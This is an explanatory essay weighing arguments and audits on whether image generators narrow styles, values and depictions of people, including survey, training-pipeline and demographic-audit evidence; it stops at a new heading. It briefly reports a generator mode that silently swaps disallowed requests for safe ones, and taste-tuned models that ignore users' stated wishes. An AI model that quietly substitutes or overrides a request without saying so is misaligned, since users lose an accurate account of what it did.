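# Do image generators narrow styles, values and the way people are shown? The argument and the evidence

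## The concern and how image generators work

An image generator makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. It uses an image model, a neural network that has learned from a very large collection of pictures what pictures look like and which words go with them. The technology reached the general public in 2022 with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Current systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 produce photorealistic scenes, posters and slides, and edit existing photographs.

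A prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified. "A family eating dinner" does not specify the family's ages, their skin colour, the food, the room, or whether the result is a photograph or a drawing, so the generator has to fill in these features. A generator's default is what it draws when the prompt leaves a feature open. Critics argue that the defaults are narrow, that pictures and the people in them therefore become more alike, and that certain values spread with them. This growing similarity is usually called homogenisation, meaning a fall in the variety of a set of images compared with a stated reference set. The reference set is necessary because a set of pictures can only be narrow relative to something else, such as the photographs on the web or the population of a country.

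### A survey in Jyväskylä

In *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation*, Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2023) provide an early record of this worry in the words of ordinary people. They handed out fliers for an online questionnaire at the 2022 Researchers' Night, a public science event at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, and 35 people completed it. Twenty-four were students and ten considered themselves artists. Only twelve had ever used an image generator, most often DALL-E Mini, an early free tool, and those twelve had written an average of about 20 prompts each. In one open question, the researchers asked what dangers respondents saw in the technology for themselves and for society. The first author alone coded the answers.

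Fake news and deepfakes were the leading concern, and lost jobs were another major one. Four respondents are quoted on sameness. Respondent 21, aged 49, gave the fullest remark, describing "a great danger of enforcing certain values" through what a generator tends to draw and what it leaves out, with human bodies as the example. This person expected systems trained on openly available art from institutions to produce "mainly white European bodies with certain aesthetics". Respondent 15, a 21-year-old artist, thought the sameness was already visible, saying "a lot of people generated by AI resemble each other a lot", with fewer faces and body types than in photography or art. Respondent 23 feared a one-sided visual culture, and respondent 20 worried about schoolbooks full of cheap generated illustrations.

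A few sentences after quoting respondent 21, Oppenlaender and colleagues credit the words about enforcing values to respondent 20 and the words about European bodies to respondent 15. The earlier workshop paper on the same survey, Oppenlaender, Visuri and colleagues (2023), *Text-to-Image Generation*, has only this second version. Probably the whole remark was respondent 21's and a sentence from the workshop paper survived the rewriting, but nothing in either text settles it. It is therefore unclear whether one person made the central remark or several people made parts of it. The two versions also differ in meaning, because the long one is a prediction about what would happen *if* developers trained on a certain kind of art, while the spliced one reads as a report of what generators already drew.

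The survey is good evidence that the worry existed by the autumn of 2022, and of the form it took. It doesn't show how common the worry was, since the respondents were few, local and self-selected, and were asked to name dangers. Oppenlaender and colleagues suspect that many respondents fixed on one idea and did not think about others. The survey also isn't evidence about the pictures, because nobody collected or counted any. It is weak evidence about causes, because 21 of the 35 respondents had no strong grasp of how a generator works. Thirteen described something like a search engine that fetches pictures, and only four separated the training of a model from its later use. Respondent 21's remark about teaching material is better informed than most on this point, but it is still a guess.

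### Five claims inside the worry

The remarks run together several claims that need different evidence.

1. **Images look alike.** Testing this means generating many pictures, measuring their variety and comparing it with a reference set, such as photographs or human illustrations of the same subjects.
2. **The people in them look alike.** Here the measure is faces, ages and bodies, whatever happens to the style and the background.
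3. **Some cultures are the default.** When a prompt names no place or people, the pictures show some places and peoples far more often than others.
4. **The cause lies in the training material or in the makers' choices.** Counting finished pictures is not enough for this one. Somebody has to change a part of the system and see whether the output changes.
5. **Viewers' outlook narrows.** This is a claim about human beings, and only a study of human beings can test it.

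Any of these claims can be true while others are false. A generator could draw a thousand different faces, all of them northern European. Another could vary ethnicity by rule and still give everybody the same smile and the same golden light. The fourth claim could be false even if the first three are true, because users may keep asking for the same things. The fifth could be false because people see generated pictures among many others. Whether leaving something out amounts to *enforcing* a value is a separate question that depends more on argument than on counting.

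### How a generator makes a picture

To understand the fourth claim, readers need to know roughly at which stages choices can be made. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly all of these stages for one current system, and other developers' documents cover the rest.

Developers begin by collecting pictures and pairing them with captions. The model learns from these pairs what words look like. Machines now write many of the captions. *Lens* (2026) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, to write long English descriptions of about 800 million pictures. What the model learns depends on which pictures the developers collect and what the captions mention. If the captioner writes "a bride" under a white dress and "an Indian bride" under a red sari, the model will learn that "bride" alone means the white dress. Not every training picture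 has a caption. In *LLaDA-Image*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) first taught the model what pictures look like, using images without captions for more than 90 per cent of their roughly 220 million training samples, and only then taught it to connect pictures with prompts.

Filters then remove much of the collection. Some do routine cleaning, such as removing broken files and duplicates. Others involve judgement. The Qwen Team removes explicit content, drops pictures that match their captions poorly and, for the later high-resolution training, keeps only those that a scoring model rates as visually appealing. Developers choose the cut-off. *Lens* uses a threshold of 3 on one automatic beauty score, and Chen and colleagues discard everything under 60 on a different one. The kinds of pictures that these models score too low become rarer in the collection before training starts.

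The selection gets stricter towards the end of training. After about 950,000 steps on the broad collection, the Qwen Team runs a final 10,000 or so on a small set of examples that passed tighter filters and that people picked by hand for their beauty.

Most image models use diffusion. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, so that rough shapes appear before details. Different starting noise gives different pictures for the same prompt, and this is the main source of variety when the wording stays fixed. The image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o is instead autoregressive, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). It builds a picture as a sequence of pieces, each depending on the ones before it, and its pictures vary because the pieces are chosen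 partly by chance.

While the noise clears, guidance pulls the picture towards the prompt. In the common method, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the system combines the two so as to push the picture further in the direction the prompt suggests. Roughly, guidance gives each possible picture *x* a weight proportional to

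p(*x*) · p(*c* | *x*)^*w*

where p(*x*) is how common such a picture is in what the model has learned, p(*c* | *x*) is how well the prompt *c* fits it, and *w* is a strength that the developer or user sets. At *w* = 1 the pictures follow the learned mixture. Some invented numbers make the effect of a higher setting plain. Take two kinds of picture that are equally common, where the prompt fits one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.6. At *w* = 1 the better-fitting kind makes up 60 per cent of the output. At *w* = 5 it makes up 88 per cent. Real systems follow the formula only approximately, but Lai and colleagues describe the same trade: stronger guidance typically gives a closer match to the prompt, often at the expense of diversity. If the model has learned a stock image of a doctor, a high setting will favour the stock image.

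Preference tuning also pushes a model towards pictures people like. Developers collect human judgements of pictures and use them to train a reward model, which scores images by predicted human preference. They then train the image model further so that its pictures score higher. The Qwen Team uses separate reward models for general beauty, for fit with the prompt and for portraits, where the score covers facial proportions and the texture of skin and hair. What counts as a well-proportioned face depends on whose judgements went into the score. The team adjusts the weights of the scores during training so that none dominates, which gives some protection against the model converging on one look. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes a comparable stage, added because the fine-tuned model still did not reliably meet users' expectations. Developers can also skip the reward model and tune directly on pairs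 of pictures in which a person preferred one to the other.

In many products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, a step known as prompt revision. OpenAI's developer guide gives the example of a prompt for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt makes both animals "cute and friendly" and asks for a "warm, heartwarming style", neither of which the user requested. The Qwen Team trains its rewriter by removing elements such as lighting, texture and background from detailed image descriptions and teaching a language model to put such details back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-PE*, go further by training the rewriter on captions of pictures selected as well designed, then using a judging model to compare the results for lighting, composition, layout and detail. Developers have a practical reason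 to rewrite prompts. With the image model held fixed, the larger of the two *Qwen-Image-PE* rewriters raised the overall score on a standard quality test from 54.36 to 62.17. But short prompts leave the most open, and the rewriter fills the gaps according to one model's standard of good design.

Finally, the company may decline to make or show the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one check that can refuse the request before it goes to the image model, another that can block the text or any uploaded image, and a last one that can block the finished picture. The policy areas tested include sexual content and violence, but also political images, religious figures and religious satire, where views of what is acceptable differ a good deal between countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode trained to turn some disallowed requests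 into safe ones and draw those instead, which is harder for the user to notice than a refusal.

Outsiders can measure how much each stage contributes to sameness much better in some systems than in others. Chen and colleagues released their model, training code and detailed recipe, so a researcher with enough computing power could change one stage, hold the rest constant and compare the pictures, an experiment called an ablation. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's training data only in general terms, as material from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. A researcher using OpenAI's developer tools can read the revised prompt and look at the picture, but cannot retrain the model with a different filter. Narrow output from a closed product could therefore have several causes, and the fourth claim is harder to establish there than the first three.

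## The argument that leaving images out enforces values

Written out in full, the worry from Jyväskylä is an argument with five premises.

1. A picture has to settle on one scene, whereas a sentence can list several.
2. When the prompt leaves the scene open, a generator settles on the same few scenes again and again.
3. People who keep seeing one way of living out a value come to think of it as the normal way.
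4. A few systems make pictures for very many people.
5. Those people had no say in the defaults.

The conclusion is that the defaults spread values nobody voted for, at the expense of whatever the pictures leave out.

The contrast between pictures and sentences comes from *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026). A language model can mention a promotion, a won race and a well-raised child in one answer about success, while an image model has to show a particular person in a particular place. This is close to true by definition, but only for a single picture. A product that returned four pictures could show all three kinds of success. The contrast therefore proves little without the claim about repetition, which researchers can check by counting.

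The claims about viewers and about reach are also factual. Katirai, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Situating the social issues of image generation models*, listed twelve major models released between early 2021 and early 2023, all made by just seven organisations. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, a philosophical study of the computer systems that stand between people, points out that such systems can reach billions of users almost at once. However, the similarity of the systems' defaults matters more than the number of systems, so seventy companies whose models all showed a family dinner the same way would be more worrying than seven whose models showed it differently.

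The claim that people had no say is partly factual, about who sets the defaults, and partly moral, that people should have had a say. Nobody votes on a newspaper's typefaces either, and few people mind, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why scenes matter more than typefaces.

### How a value becomes a scene

The usual reason is that people understand abstract values through concrete examples. Psychologists use the term "value instantiation" for a particular scene or action by which someone recognises a value. It is an instance of the value, as a fork is an instance of cutlery.

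In surveys across more than 50 countries, people rank values in much the same order, and a person's country accounts for only 2 to 12 per cent of the differences between individuals. Many people nevertheless believe that foreigners hold different values. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, tested one possible explanation, that people agree on a value but think of different things when they hear its name. Earlier research had found something like this in Turkey, where people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported equality between men and women less.

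For their first study, Hanel and colleagues recruited 630 people, mostly students, in João Pessoa in north-east Brazil, Dharwad in south-west India and Cardiff in Wales. Each person took four of 23 values and, for each, listed typical situations in which it mattered, who was involved and what they were doing, which gave about 35 respondents per value in each country. The researchers counted words by computer, reread the answers for context, and looked for examples that at least half of a country's respondents had given. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in Britain met this threshold, spread over 11 of the values, and none did in India. No example of success reached half in any country.

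Two differences between countries were large. Sixty-two per cent of the Brazilians named putting rubbish in a bin as a way to protect the environment, against 3 per cent of the Indians. Fifty-seven per cent of the British named art as an example of creativity, against 6 per cent of the Indians. Some less common answers had an obvious local source, such as competitive entrance exams for success and electric fences for family security in Brazil, or caste for equality in India. But local conditions don't explain everything. Respondents in the dry north-east of Brazil mentioned saving water more often than those in rainy Wales, but the Indians, who also live with water shortages, hardly mentioned it.

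In the second study, Hanel and colleagues tested whether people recognise examples of values that they would not have thought of themselves. A further 677 people, 427 in Brazil and 250 in Britain, read short examples such as "saving water" and chose which of six values each one promoted. The researchers left India out because they had found many of the Indian answers hard to interpret, probably because of the respondents' English. They counted an example as matched if people chose the intended value significantly more often than any other option. Of 137 examples, 86 were matched in both countries, and only five showed a large difference between the countries. For travelling, for instance, 84 per cent of the Brazilians chose pleasure, while 75 per cent of the British chose freedom.

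De Rosa Palmini and colleagues cite this work as cross-cultural evidence that people share values but associate them with different situations. That is correct, but most of the variety was within each country, and Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in different countries instantiate values "similarly". Small groups of students can't show how whole nations think, and respondents may have left out examples that seemed too obvious to mention. Still, the answers suggest that Brazil, India and Britain each lack a standard scene of success. A generator that always showed one scene would therefore narrow the range for everyone, including the British, rather than replace other countries' standard scenes with one country's. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues later compared the same answers with generated pictures and found that the answers varied much more, with an effective number of 15.20 situations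 per value against 3.46 for the pictures. Part of that gap may come from the instructions, since each respondent had to list several situations.

The matching study is more reassuring. People readily recognised examples that had rarely occurred to their compatriots, so repeatedly seeing one scene is unlikely to make the others unintelligible. Repetition might, however, change which example comes to mind first. That could still matter, because in an earlier experiment that Hanel and colleagues describe, thinking about a typical example of a value, rather than an unusual one, made people more likely to act on that value afterwards. The participants were not looking at generated pictures, so the experiment supports the claim about viewers only indirectly.

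### Scores, adaptation and rule by design

A stronger version of the argument concerns preference tuning. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers who tune image models towards general taste end up overriding users who want something else, such as a blurred photograph, clashing colours or a frightened face. They accept that a population has a statistical average taste and that a model may reasonably follow it by default. They object when the model still follows it after a user has asked for something else, and write that such a model serves "an imaginary, abstract person".

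One example is a reward model called HPSv3. Nearly 89 per cent of the people who judged pictures for it were between 18 and 40. To take part, judges had to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time. The developers then trained the model only on pairs of pictures where confidence in the judges' shared verdict exceeded 95 per cent. Unusual tastes show up as disagreement, so these filters remove most of them before training.

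Guo and colleagues describe the result as value capture. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) sets three conditions for it: a person has a value that is rich or still forming; their surroundings offer a simplified version of it, often a number; and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen's opening example is a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

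Beauty is a rich value and a reward score is a simple version of it, but it is less clear whose rich value the score replaces. A model in training has none to lose, so the developers are better candidates. However, Nguyen excludes people who use a number as a stand-in and keep checking it against what they care about, though not people who treat a higher score as proof of a better picture. The Qwen Team may be doing something like that checking when it balances several reward models so that none dominates.

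Users never see the score, so it can't capture them directly. Nguyen's variant, application capture, fits them better. In application capture, a person keeps describing a value in the same words but uses an outside standard to judge what meets it. A textbook editor might sincerely believe that success takes many forms and still accept whatever scene the generator produces for "success". Nguyen does not think capture is always wrong. Ready-made values save effort and make people easier to understand, but they fit one's own circumstances less well.

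Guo and colleagues coined the term "reversed alignment". Developers speak of aligning a model with people, but Guo and colleagues think users also become aligned with the model and the average taste it encodes. A user who asks for a bleak picture and receives a cheerful one may conclude that the request was wrong. If the model ignores requests and the user accepts the results, the user's pictures move towards the average. Whether the user's taste changes too is a psychological question, on which Guo and colleagues offer no evidence because their experiments measured image models and reward models.

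Their most political charge rests on Lazar's account of how designers can govern without giving commands. People can break a law and risk the penalty, but a designer can build a system that makes the forbidden act impossible. Meta did this in its virtual world, where a personal boundary stops one user's avatar from groping another's. Lazar calls this pre-emptive governance, and counts much of the "alignment" of generative AI as an example, because its real aim is to stop users from making things the company has ruled out. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a digital city where nobody can break any norm. The city needs no laws or obedience, but Lazar argues that its inhabitants could still ask who gave the designers the right to choose the norms.

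Applied to taste, the charge is that a developer whose model will not make an ugly picture has taken away the user's "resistibility", the chance to dissent from the norm. This argument works when a model refuses or ignores a request. It applies poorly to an ordinary default, because the user can still ask for something else. It is also weaker when the user can turn to another generator or draw the picture by hand.

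Lazar does not want to abolish this kind of power, because people value the systems too much to give them up and somebody has to stop users from harming one another through them. Lazar asks that those who hold the power use it for good ends, follow proper procedures and have authority from the community they govern. The last requirement gives the strongest support to the complaint that nobody voted, because a company could draw an admirably varied set of families and still fail to meet it by deciding everything alone.

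But a vote might not produce more varied pictures. Nguyen describes "value swamping", in which people participate fully in setting a shared goal but still lose the details, because a large group can only agree on what everybody understands. For instance, university staff defending the humanities wanted creative appointments but settled for percentages that successive representatives could track. A worldwide vote on how to draw a family would probably lose details in the same way. Nguyen's remedy is "value federalism", which leaves some values to smaller groups or individuals. Nguyen thinks climate targets justify a common standard, but the benefit of a common standard for family life is much harder to see.

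### What "enforce" could mean

Much of the disagreement is about what "enforce" means. The word sometimes implies that somebody wanted certain values to spread and built the system to spread them. Developers do intend some of the narrowing, since they write the content rules and choose the beauty filters. It is much harder to believe that anyone meant to make faces look alike, and Lazar notes that the social effects of such systems never simply match their designers' plans. Evidence of intention has to come from documents and instructions, because the pictures would look the same whether or not anybody intended the narrowing.

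Enforcement can also mean constraint, which doesn't require ill will. A constrained user cannot get a different picture, or can get one only with unreasonable effort. Researchers can test this by asking the generator for what is missing and checking the images it produces.

In the weakest sense, enforcing a value only means influencing people towards it. Every option stays open, but the default changes what people make, expect or regard as normal. The five premises support only this sense, because they don't include any claim that someone intended the narrowing or that users can't escape it. Influence can still be a form of power, which Lazar defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. That definition doesn't require a plan. But "enforce" ordinarily suggests a rule backed by a penalty, so critics who mean "influence" would be clearer if they used that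 word.

### Objections and replies

Every picture of a family shows a particular family, so no picture can be neutral and every generator must have defaults. Katirai and colleagues accept that ambiguous prompts are unavoidable, and Guo and colleagues accept general taste as a starting point. The need for defaults doesn't justify giving everyone the same family, because a default can be a mix of pictures. Katirai and colleagues recommend a principle from earlier research, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". Choosing the mix is difficult. A developer could match the world's population, match the user's country or give every group an equal share, but each choice favours somebody, so critics have to say which mix would be better.

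Users can also ask for something else. Guo and colleagues report that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image make unconventional pictures on request, although several models tuned for taste often failed to. The charge of constraint is therefore weak for the better products, at least on style. But a user has to notice that something is missing before asking for it. Katirai and colleagues cite a warning that users often take a biased picture for a one-off mistake, and someone who sees only one picture has little reason to think otherwise. Asking also takes the right words, and this extra work, though small for each picture, always falls on the people whom the default omits. A bride who will wear red, for example, has to say so every time because the default dress is white.

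Stock photography and advertising were narrow long before 2022. If generators merely continue the habit, they have added nothing to the problem, and they should be compared with the pictures that people would otherwise have used. A generator may even widen the choice for somebody who needs a picture that no agency sells. However, a buyer of stock photographs can browse alternatives by many photographers, whereas a generator's user sees pictures that one system has made to order. Responsibility is also easier to assign for a generator's defaults, which its owner can change, than for an industry's visual habits, which are more like customs. Lazar observes that no single person controls a language or a set of customs, and that both change slowly, while a company can decide to alter a system for all its users.

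One defence of image generators is that they may only reflect society. If most nurses are women, a generator that usually draws a nurse as a woman reflects that fact. If its pictures are accurate, the complaint is as much about society as about the generator. But there are reasons to doubt their accuracy. Pictures on the web are not a representative sample of the population, and developers filter them by their own standards of beauty. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, a paper on language models, adds that generative models tend to overproduce what is common in their training data and lose what is rare, even if the data match the world. Researchers can measure this kind of exaggeration, such as a 60 per cent majority becoming 90 per cent in the generated images. Even an accurate generator might have some influence. Rios-Sialer, drawing on the philosopher Sara Ahmed,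 describes defaults as paths that form through repetition, as a footpath can grow into a busy road. The comparison illustrates how this influence might work but is not evidence for it.

The last difficulty is that variety depends on which differences count. Rios-Sialer points out that a set of texts can have a large vocabulary and convey essentially the same meaning. Because people disagree about which differences matter, Rios-Sialer rejects any universal measure and asks the people concerned to name the differences they care about. Researchers can still test a claim of homogenisation if the critic names a feature, such as age, and a reference set, such as a census. For style, there is no correct proportion of blurred or gloomy pictures, and Guo and colleagues propose judging a model by whether it follows the user's wishes. If developers alone choose what to measure, Lazar's question about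 authority applies to the measurements as well as to the pictures.

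## Experiments on how values, people and styles are drawn

The simplest way to find out whether a generator repeats itself is to give it the same short prompt many times, sort the pictures by what they show, and count how many fall into each group. Researchers call a systematic test that uses a fixed set of prompts an audit. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first audit of how generators draw human values. Their audit directly tests the premise that a generator keeps producing the same few scenes.

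### Seventy values, 28,000 pictures

The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory sorts them into ten domains, including achievement, power, security, hedonism and benevolence. Schwartz's list has 56 values, such as success, creativity and helpfulness, and the researchers added closely related ones to bring the total to 70. For each value they wrote one prompt for its presence and one for its absence, usually as short as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Four models each drew the 140 prompts 50 times from different starting noise, which gave 28,000 pictures. The models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, which anyone can download, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is a closed product.

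There were too many pictures to sort by hand, so a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, described each one under five headings: the people's age and sex, their appearance, the objects, the setting and the action. A second model converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers, and a clustering program grouped the descriptions with similar numbers. This produced 121 recurring scenes, such as a man in a suit at an office desk. A language model then named the scenes and merged them into 56 broader situations, such as office work, that don't depend on who is shown.

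To measure variety, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues used what they call breadth, the effective number of different scenes in a set of images. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the images that fall into each scene, then

breadth = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

Suppose 50 images show three scenes, in groups of 30, 10 and 10. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, their squares add up to 0.44, and the breadth is 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3. Three equal groups would score exactly 3, but this set is less varied because one scene is so common. Rare scenes add very little to the breadth, so a set with 46 images of one scene and one image of each of four others scores only 1.2.

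The average breadth for positive prompts was 4.69 scenes and 3.50 situations. The gap means that some of the variety came from changing the person or the clothes while the activity stayed the same. Negative prompts gave slightly more varied pictures, averaging 5.37 scenes and 3.86 situations.

Success was among the narrowest values. The suited man at a desk accounted for 62.8 per cent of the pictures of success, and FLUX.2 put all 50 of its successful people in a single scene. Pleasure had more scenes, but they were similar: women in swimwear on a beach (27.7 per cent), women lounging in a silk robe with wine (15.8 per cent) and women drinking cocktails by the sea (14.3 per cent). Achievement was the narrowest domain, with a breadth of 2.34 situations, and benevolence was the widest, with 4.65.

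The people varied little too. One person appeared alone in 89 per cent of the positive pictures, and in 62.8 per cent of those for benevolence, even though that value is about treating others well. Men appeared in 60.6 per cent of the positive pictures and women in 30.6 per cent. Men made up more than 80 per cent of the creative, ambitious and successful people, while women were more common in pictures of freedom and pleasure. Adults appeared in 91.4 per cent of the positive pictures. Older people appeared in 5.2 per cent, mostly in pictures of wisdom, and children almost never appeared without adults. Only 1.7 per cent of the pictures showed the clothes or tools of a trade, so successful people were very rarely shown as cooks or engineers, for example.

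Stable Diffusion 3.5, the oldest of the four models, was clearly the most varied, with a breadth of 7.64 scenes. The other three scored between 3.30 and 4.14, with no significant differences among them. Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures also scored lower for beauty on an automatic scale than those of FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. These results would be consistent with a trade-off between variety and polish, but the models come from different makers and differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish one.

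### How much the method explains

A prompt for "a successful person" asks for one person, which could explain why most of the pictures show one. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues therefore repeated the test with "a group of successful people" and "an image representing success". The last wording doesn't mention a person, yet 78.4 per cent of the pictures still showed somebody alone, compared with 90.4 per cent for the original wording in this test. Groups rose only from 6.7 to 7.7 per cent. The singular prompt therefore explains some of the pictures of people alone, but not most of them. It explains very little about the settings, activities and signs of social status, which hardly changed with the wording.

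The automatic descriptions are a harder problem. When the researchers checked 100 by hand, 83 were accurate in detail and 17 were correct but vague, such as "outdoors" for a street. Vague descriptions make different scenes count as one, which lowers the measured breadth. Descriptions from two other vision-language models put the combinations of image generator and value in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 or higher, so the comparisons between values and between generators look sound. The absolute numbers are less certain because all three models' descriptions could be too vague. The paper's figures don't always match, either. The breadth for influence is 7.33 scenes in the text and 3.32 in an appendix, perhaps because one figure pools the four generators and the other averages them. Breadth also doesn't measure variety in style or faces, so fifty different men at fifty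 different desks, each in different light, would still count as one scene.

Whether three or four situations is a narrow range depends on the reference set, which here is the survey by Hanel and colleagues. The comparison uses answers from 227 people in Britain and 214 in India on 21 of the values. To match the 50 pictures per value, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 answers at random, which gave the averages already mentioned, 15.20 situations for people and 3.46 for the models. People's answers were broader for every value. The gap was smallest for "a varied life", at 10.59 against 6.23. For success, people mentioned athletic training, exams and promotion, none of which made up more than 12 per cent of the answers, while office work made up 70.2 per cent of the pictures. Across all the values, the two sources covered a similar range, with 52 kinds of situation in the answers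 and 45 in the pictures, so the models can evidently draw many situations but mostly repeat a few for any one value.

The human breadth of 15 was measured across several hundred people, who could reach it together even if each of them thought of only two situations. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an individual illustrator would be more varied than a generator. A large group is still a fair reference for the worry about visual culture, because many different illustrators would otherwise have made the pictures that one model now makes for everybody.

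Pooling two countries and then comparing them with single models is less fair, but some arithmetic suggests that this can't explain the gap. If the British and Indian answers had nothing in common, pooling them would roughly double the breadth, so each country alone would still have averaged somewhere above 7. Pooling the models wouldn't narrow the gap much either. If one situation accounts for 70.2 per cent of the pictures of success, the formula caps the breadth at about 2, however varied the remaining pictures are. A bigger problem is that some answers, such as "being loyal to a friend who is in trouble", are easy to write but hard to recognise in a picture, which may explain part of the gap. I trust the direction of the result much more than its size.

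### Asking for the missing scenes

A narrow default constrains users only if they can't get anything else. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues tested whether they could, using the three downloadable models and the 20 values with the least varied pictures. They listed what was missing from each model's pictures of a value, such as homes or groups. A language model then wrote 20 new scenes to fill the gaps. One scene for the value "success" was a group of people of different ages celebrating at home. The image model drew each new scene twice, and the researchers mixed these 40 pictures with 10 ordinary ones.

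They introduced the scenes in two ways. The first method added the description to the end of the prompt. The second left the prompt alone and nudged its internal numerical form towards the new scene during the early steps of drawing. For FLUX.2, breadth rose from 3.30 to 18.7 with the first method and 21.5 with the second. It rose from 3.48 to 25.0 and 22.1 respectively for Qwen-Image, and from 7.64 to 17.3 and 22.2 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

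Much of this gain comes from the experiment's design, because the language model was told to write scenes that differed from the usual ones. If an image model drew exactly what it was told, each new scene would appear in 2 of the 50 pictures, the 10 ordinary pictures would be about as varied as before, and the formula would give a breadth of about 23 for FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, which is close to what they reached. The starting figures are also doubtful, because the 7.64 given for Stable Diffusion 3.5 should cover only the 20 narrowest values but is identical to its average over all the values.

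The experiment does establish that the models can draw the missing scenes, which counts against the claim of constraint. The variety barely lowered automatic beauty scores for FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, although Stable Diffusion 3.5's score fell from 5.41 to just over 4. Some of the stereotype remained. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a successful person spending time with family, the person often still wore a suit, whereas the family scene without the word "successful" showed no clear sign of formal dress.

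### Patients, bodies and ages

The value audit did not measure ethnicity, body size or disability, which were closer to what the respondents in Jyväskylä feared. Pictures of patients are useful for studying these traits because, for many diseases, there are figures on who actually has them. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) collected 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases from Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney. Two people rated each picture for sex, age, ethnicity and weight, and agreed closely. The table gives percentages of the pictures beside the comparison figures.

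| | Adobe | Bing | Meta | Midjourney | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 87 | 68 | 28 | 78 | 20 (patients) |
| Normal weight | 96 | 88 | 93 | 93 | 63 (general population) |
| Overweight | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 32 (general population) |
| Male | 49 | 55 | 48 | 42 | 52 (patients) |

Contrary to the usual expectation, no product drew far too many men. Meta came much closer than the others on ethnicity. The 20 per cent figure depends on the reference population, and a hospital in Munich or Boston would choose a different population. But Adobe's 87 per cent would be hard to justify for this mixture of diseases, which includes sickle cell disease and malaria.

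All four products showed a narrow range of body weights. Obesity was one of the 29 diseases and accounted for about 3.5 per cent of the pictures. If the generators drew those patients as overweight, they drew almost no other patients that way. Wiegand and colleagues advise caution about this result because many pictures showed only part of the body and weight is difficult to judge from a face.

A generator can also show more variety than exists in reality on one feature, even if it shows much less on another. Adobe and Meta, and to some extent Midjourney, drew both men and women with prostate cancer and with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that the companies had added measures to balance the sexes, and that these applied even to diseases only one sex can have. Among 14 diseases that mainly affect a particular group, Midjourney got the basic facts right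 for nine and Adobe for two.

Changing one word in a prompt can change the kind of people shown in the pictures. In spring 2024 Senft Everson, Gaysynsky and colleagues (2025), in *What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?*, compared 80 pictures of a "cancer survivor" with 80 of a "cancer patient", half from DALL-E 3 and half from Stable Diffusion. They used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, which they told not to change their prompts. The two terms largely overlap, since the US National Cancer Institute counts people as survivors from the day of diagnosis. Yet 51 per cent of the survivors looked like young adults, compared with 19 per cent of the patients, and 80 per cent looked healthy, compared with 21 per cent. About four in five people in both sets looked like women, and pink, the colour of breast cancer campaigns, was prominent even in pictures of men.

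The coders also noticed that every survivor looked thin, but they had not planned to record body size, so this is an informal observation. According to earlier research that Senft Everson and colleagues cite, magazines showed breast cancer survivors as young and well groomed long before image generators did, and the generators seem to have continued that pattern.

Other audits found similar patterns but measured them less precisely. Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, interpreted 180 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and found that the default person was white, able-bodied and masculine. They chose prompts about privilege and disadvantage and read the pictures closely instead of counting, so their work doesn't show how often the pattern occurs. *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* reports that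 DALL-E 2 drew older adults with little variety and mostly neutral or negative expressions, though that model is now only of historical interest.

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), 60 social media users judged 1,200 pictures generated from prompts about looks, and saw lighter skin in 86.5 per cent and younger people in 74 per cent. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 systems, also found that generated faces were more attractive than real ones. But when Kwon (2025) asked four models for ugliness in *Draw an Ugly Person*, old white men appeared disproportionately often in the 624 pictures. Kwon thinks that efforts to avoid insulting minorities may have moved the unflattering traits onto the majority. Similarly, the share of men in the value audit rose from 60.6 per cent for positive values to 84.8 per cent for negative ones. Kwon's explanation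 remains a guess, because nobody tested the models with the safeguards switched off.

### Disability and the wheelchair

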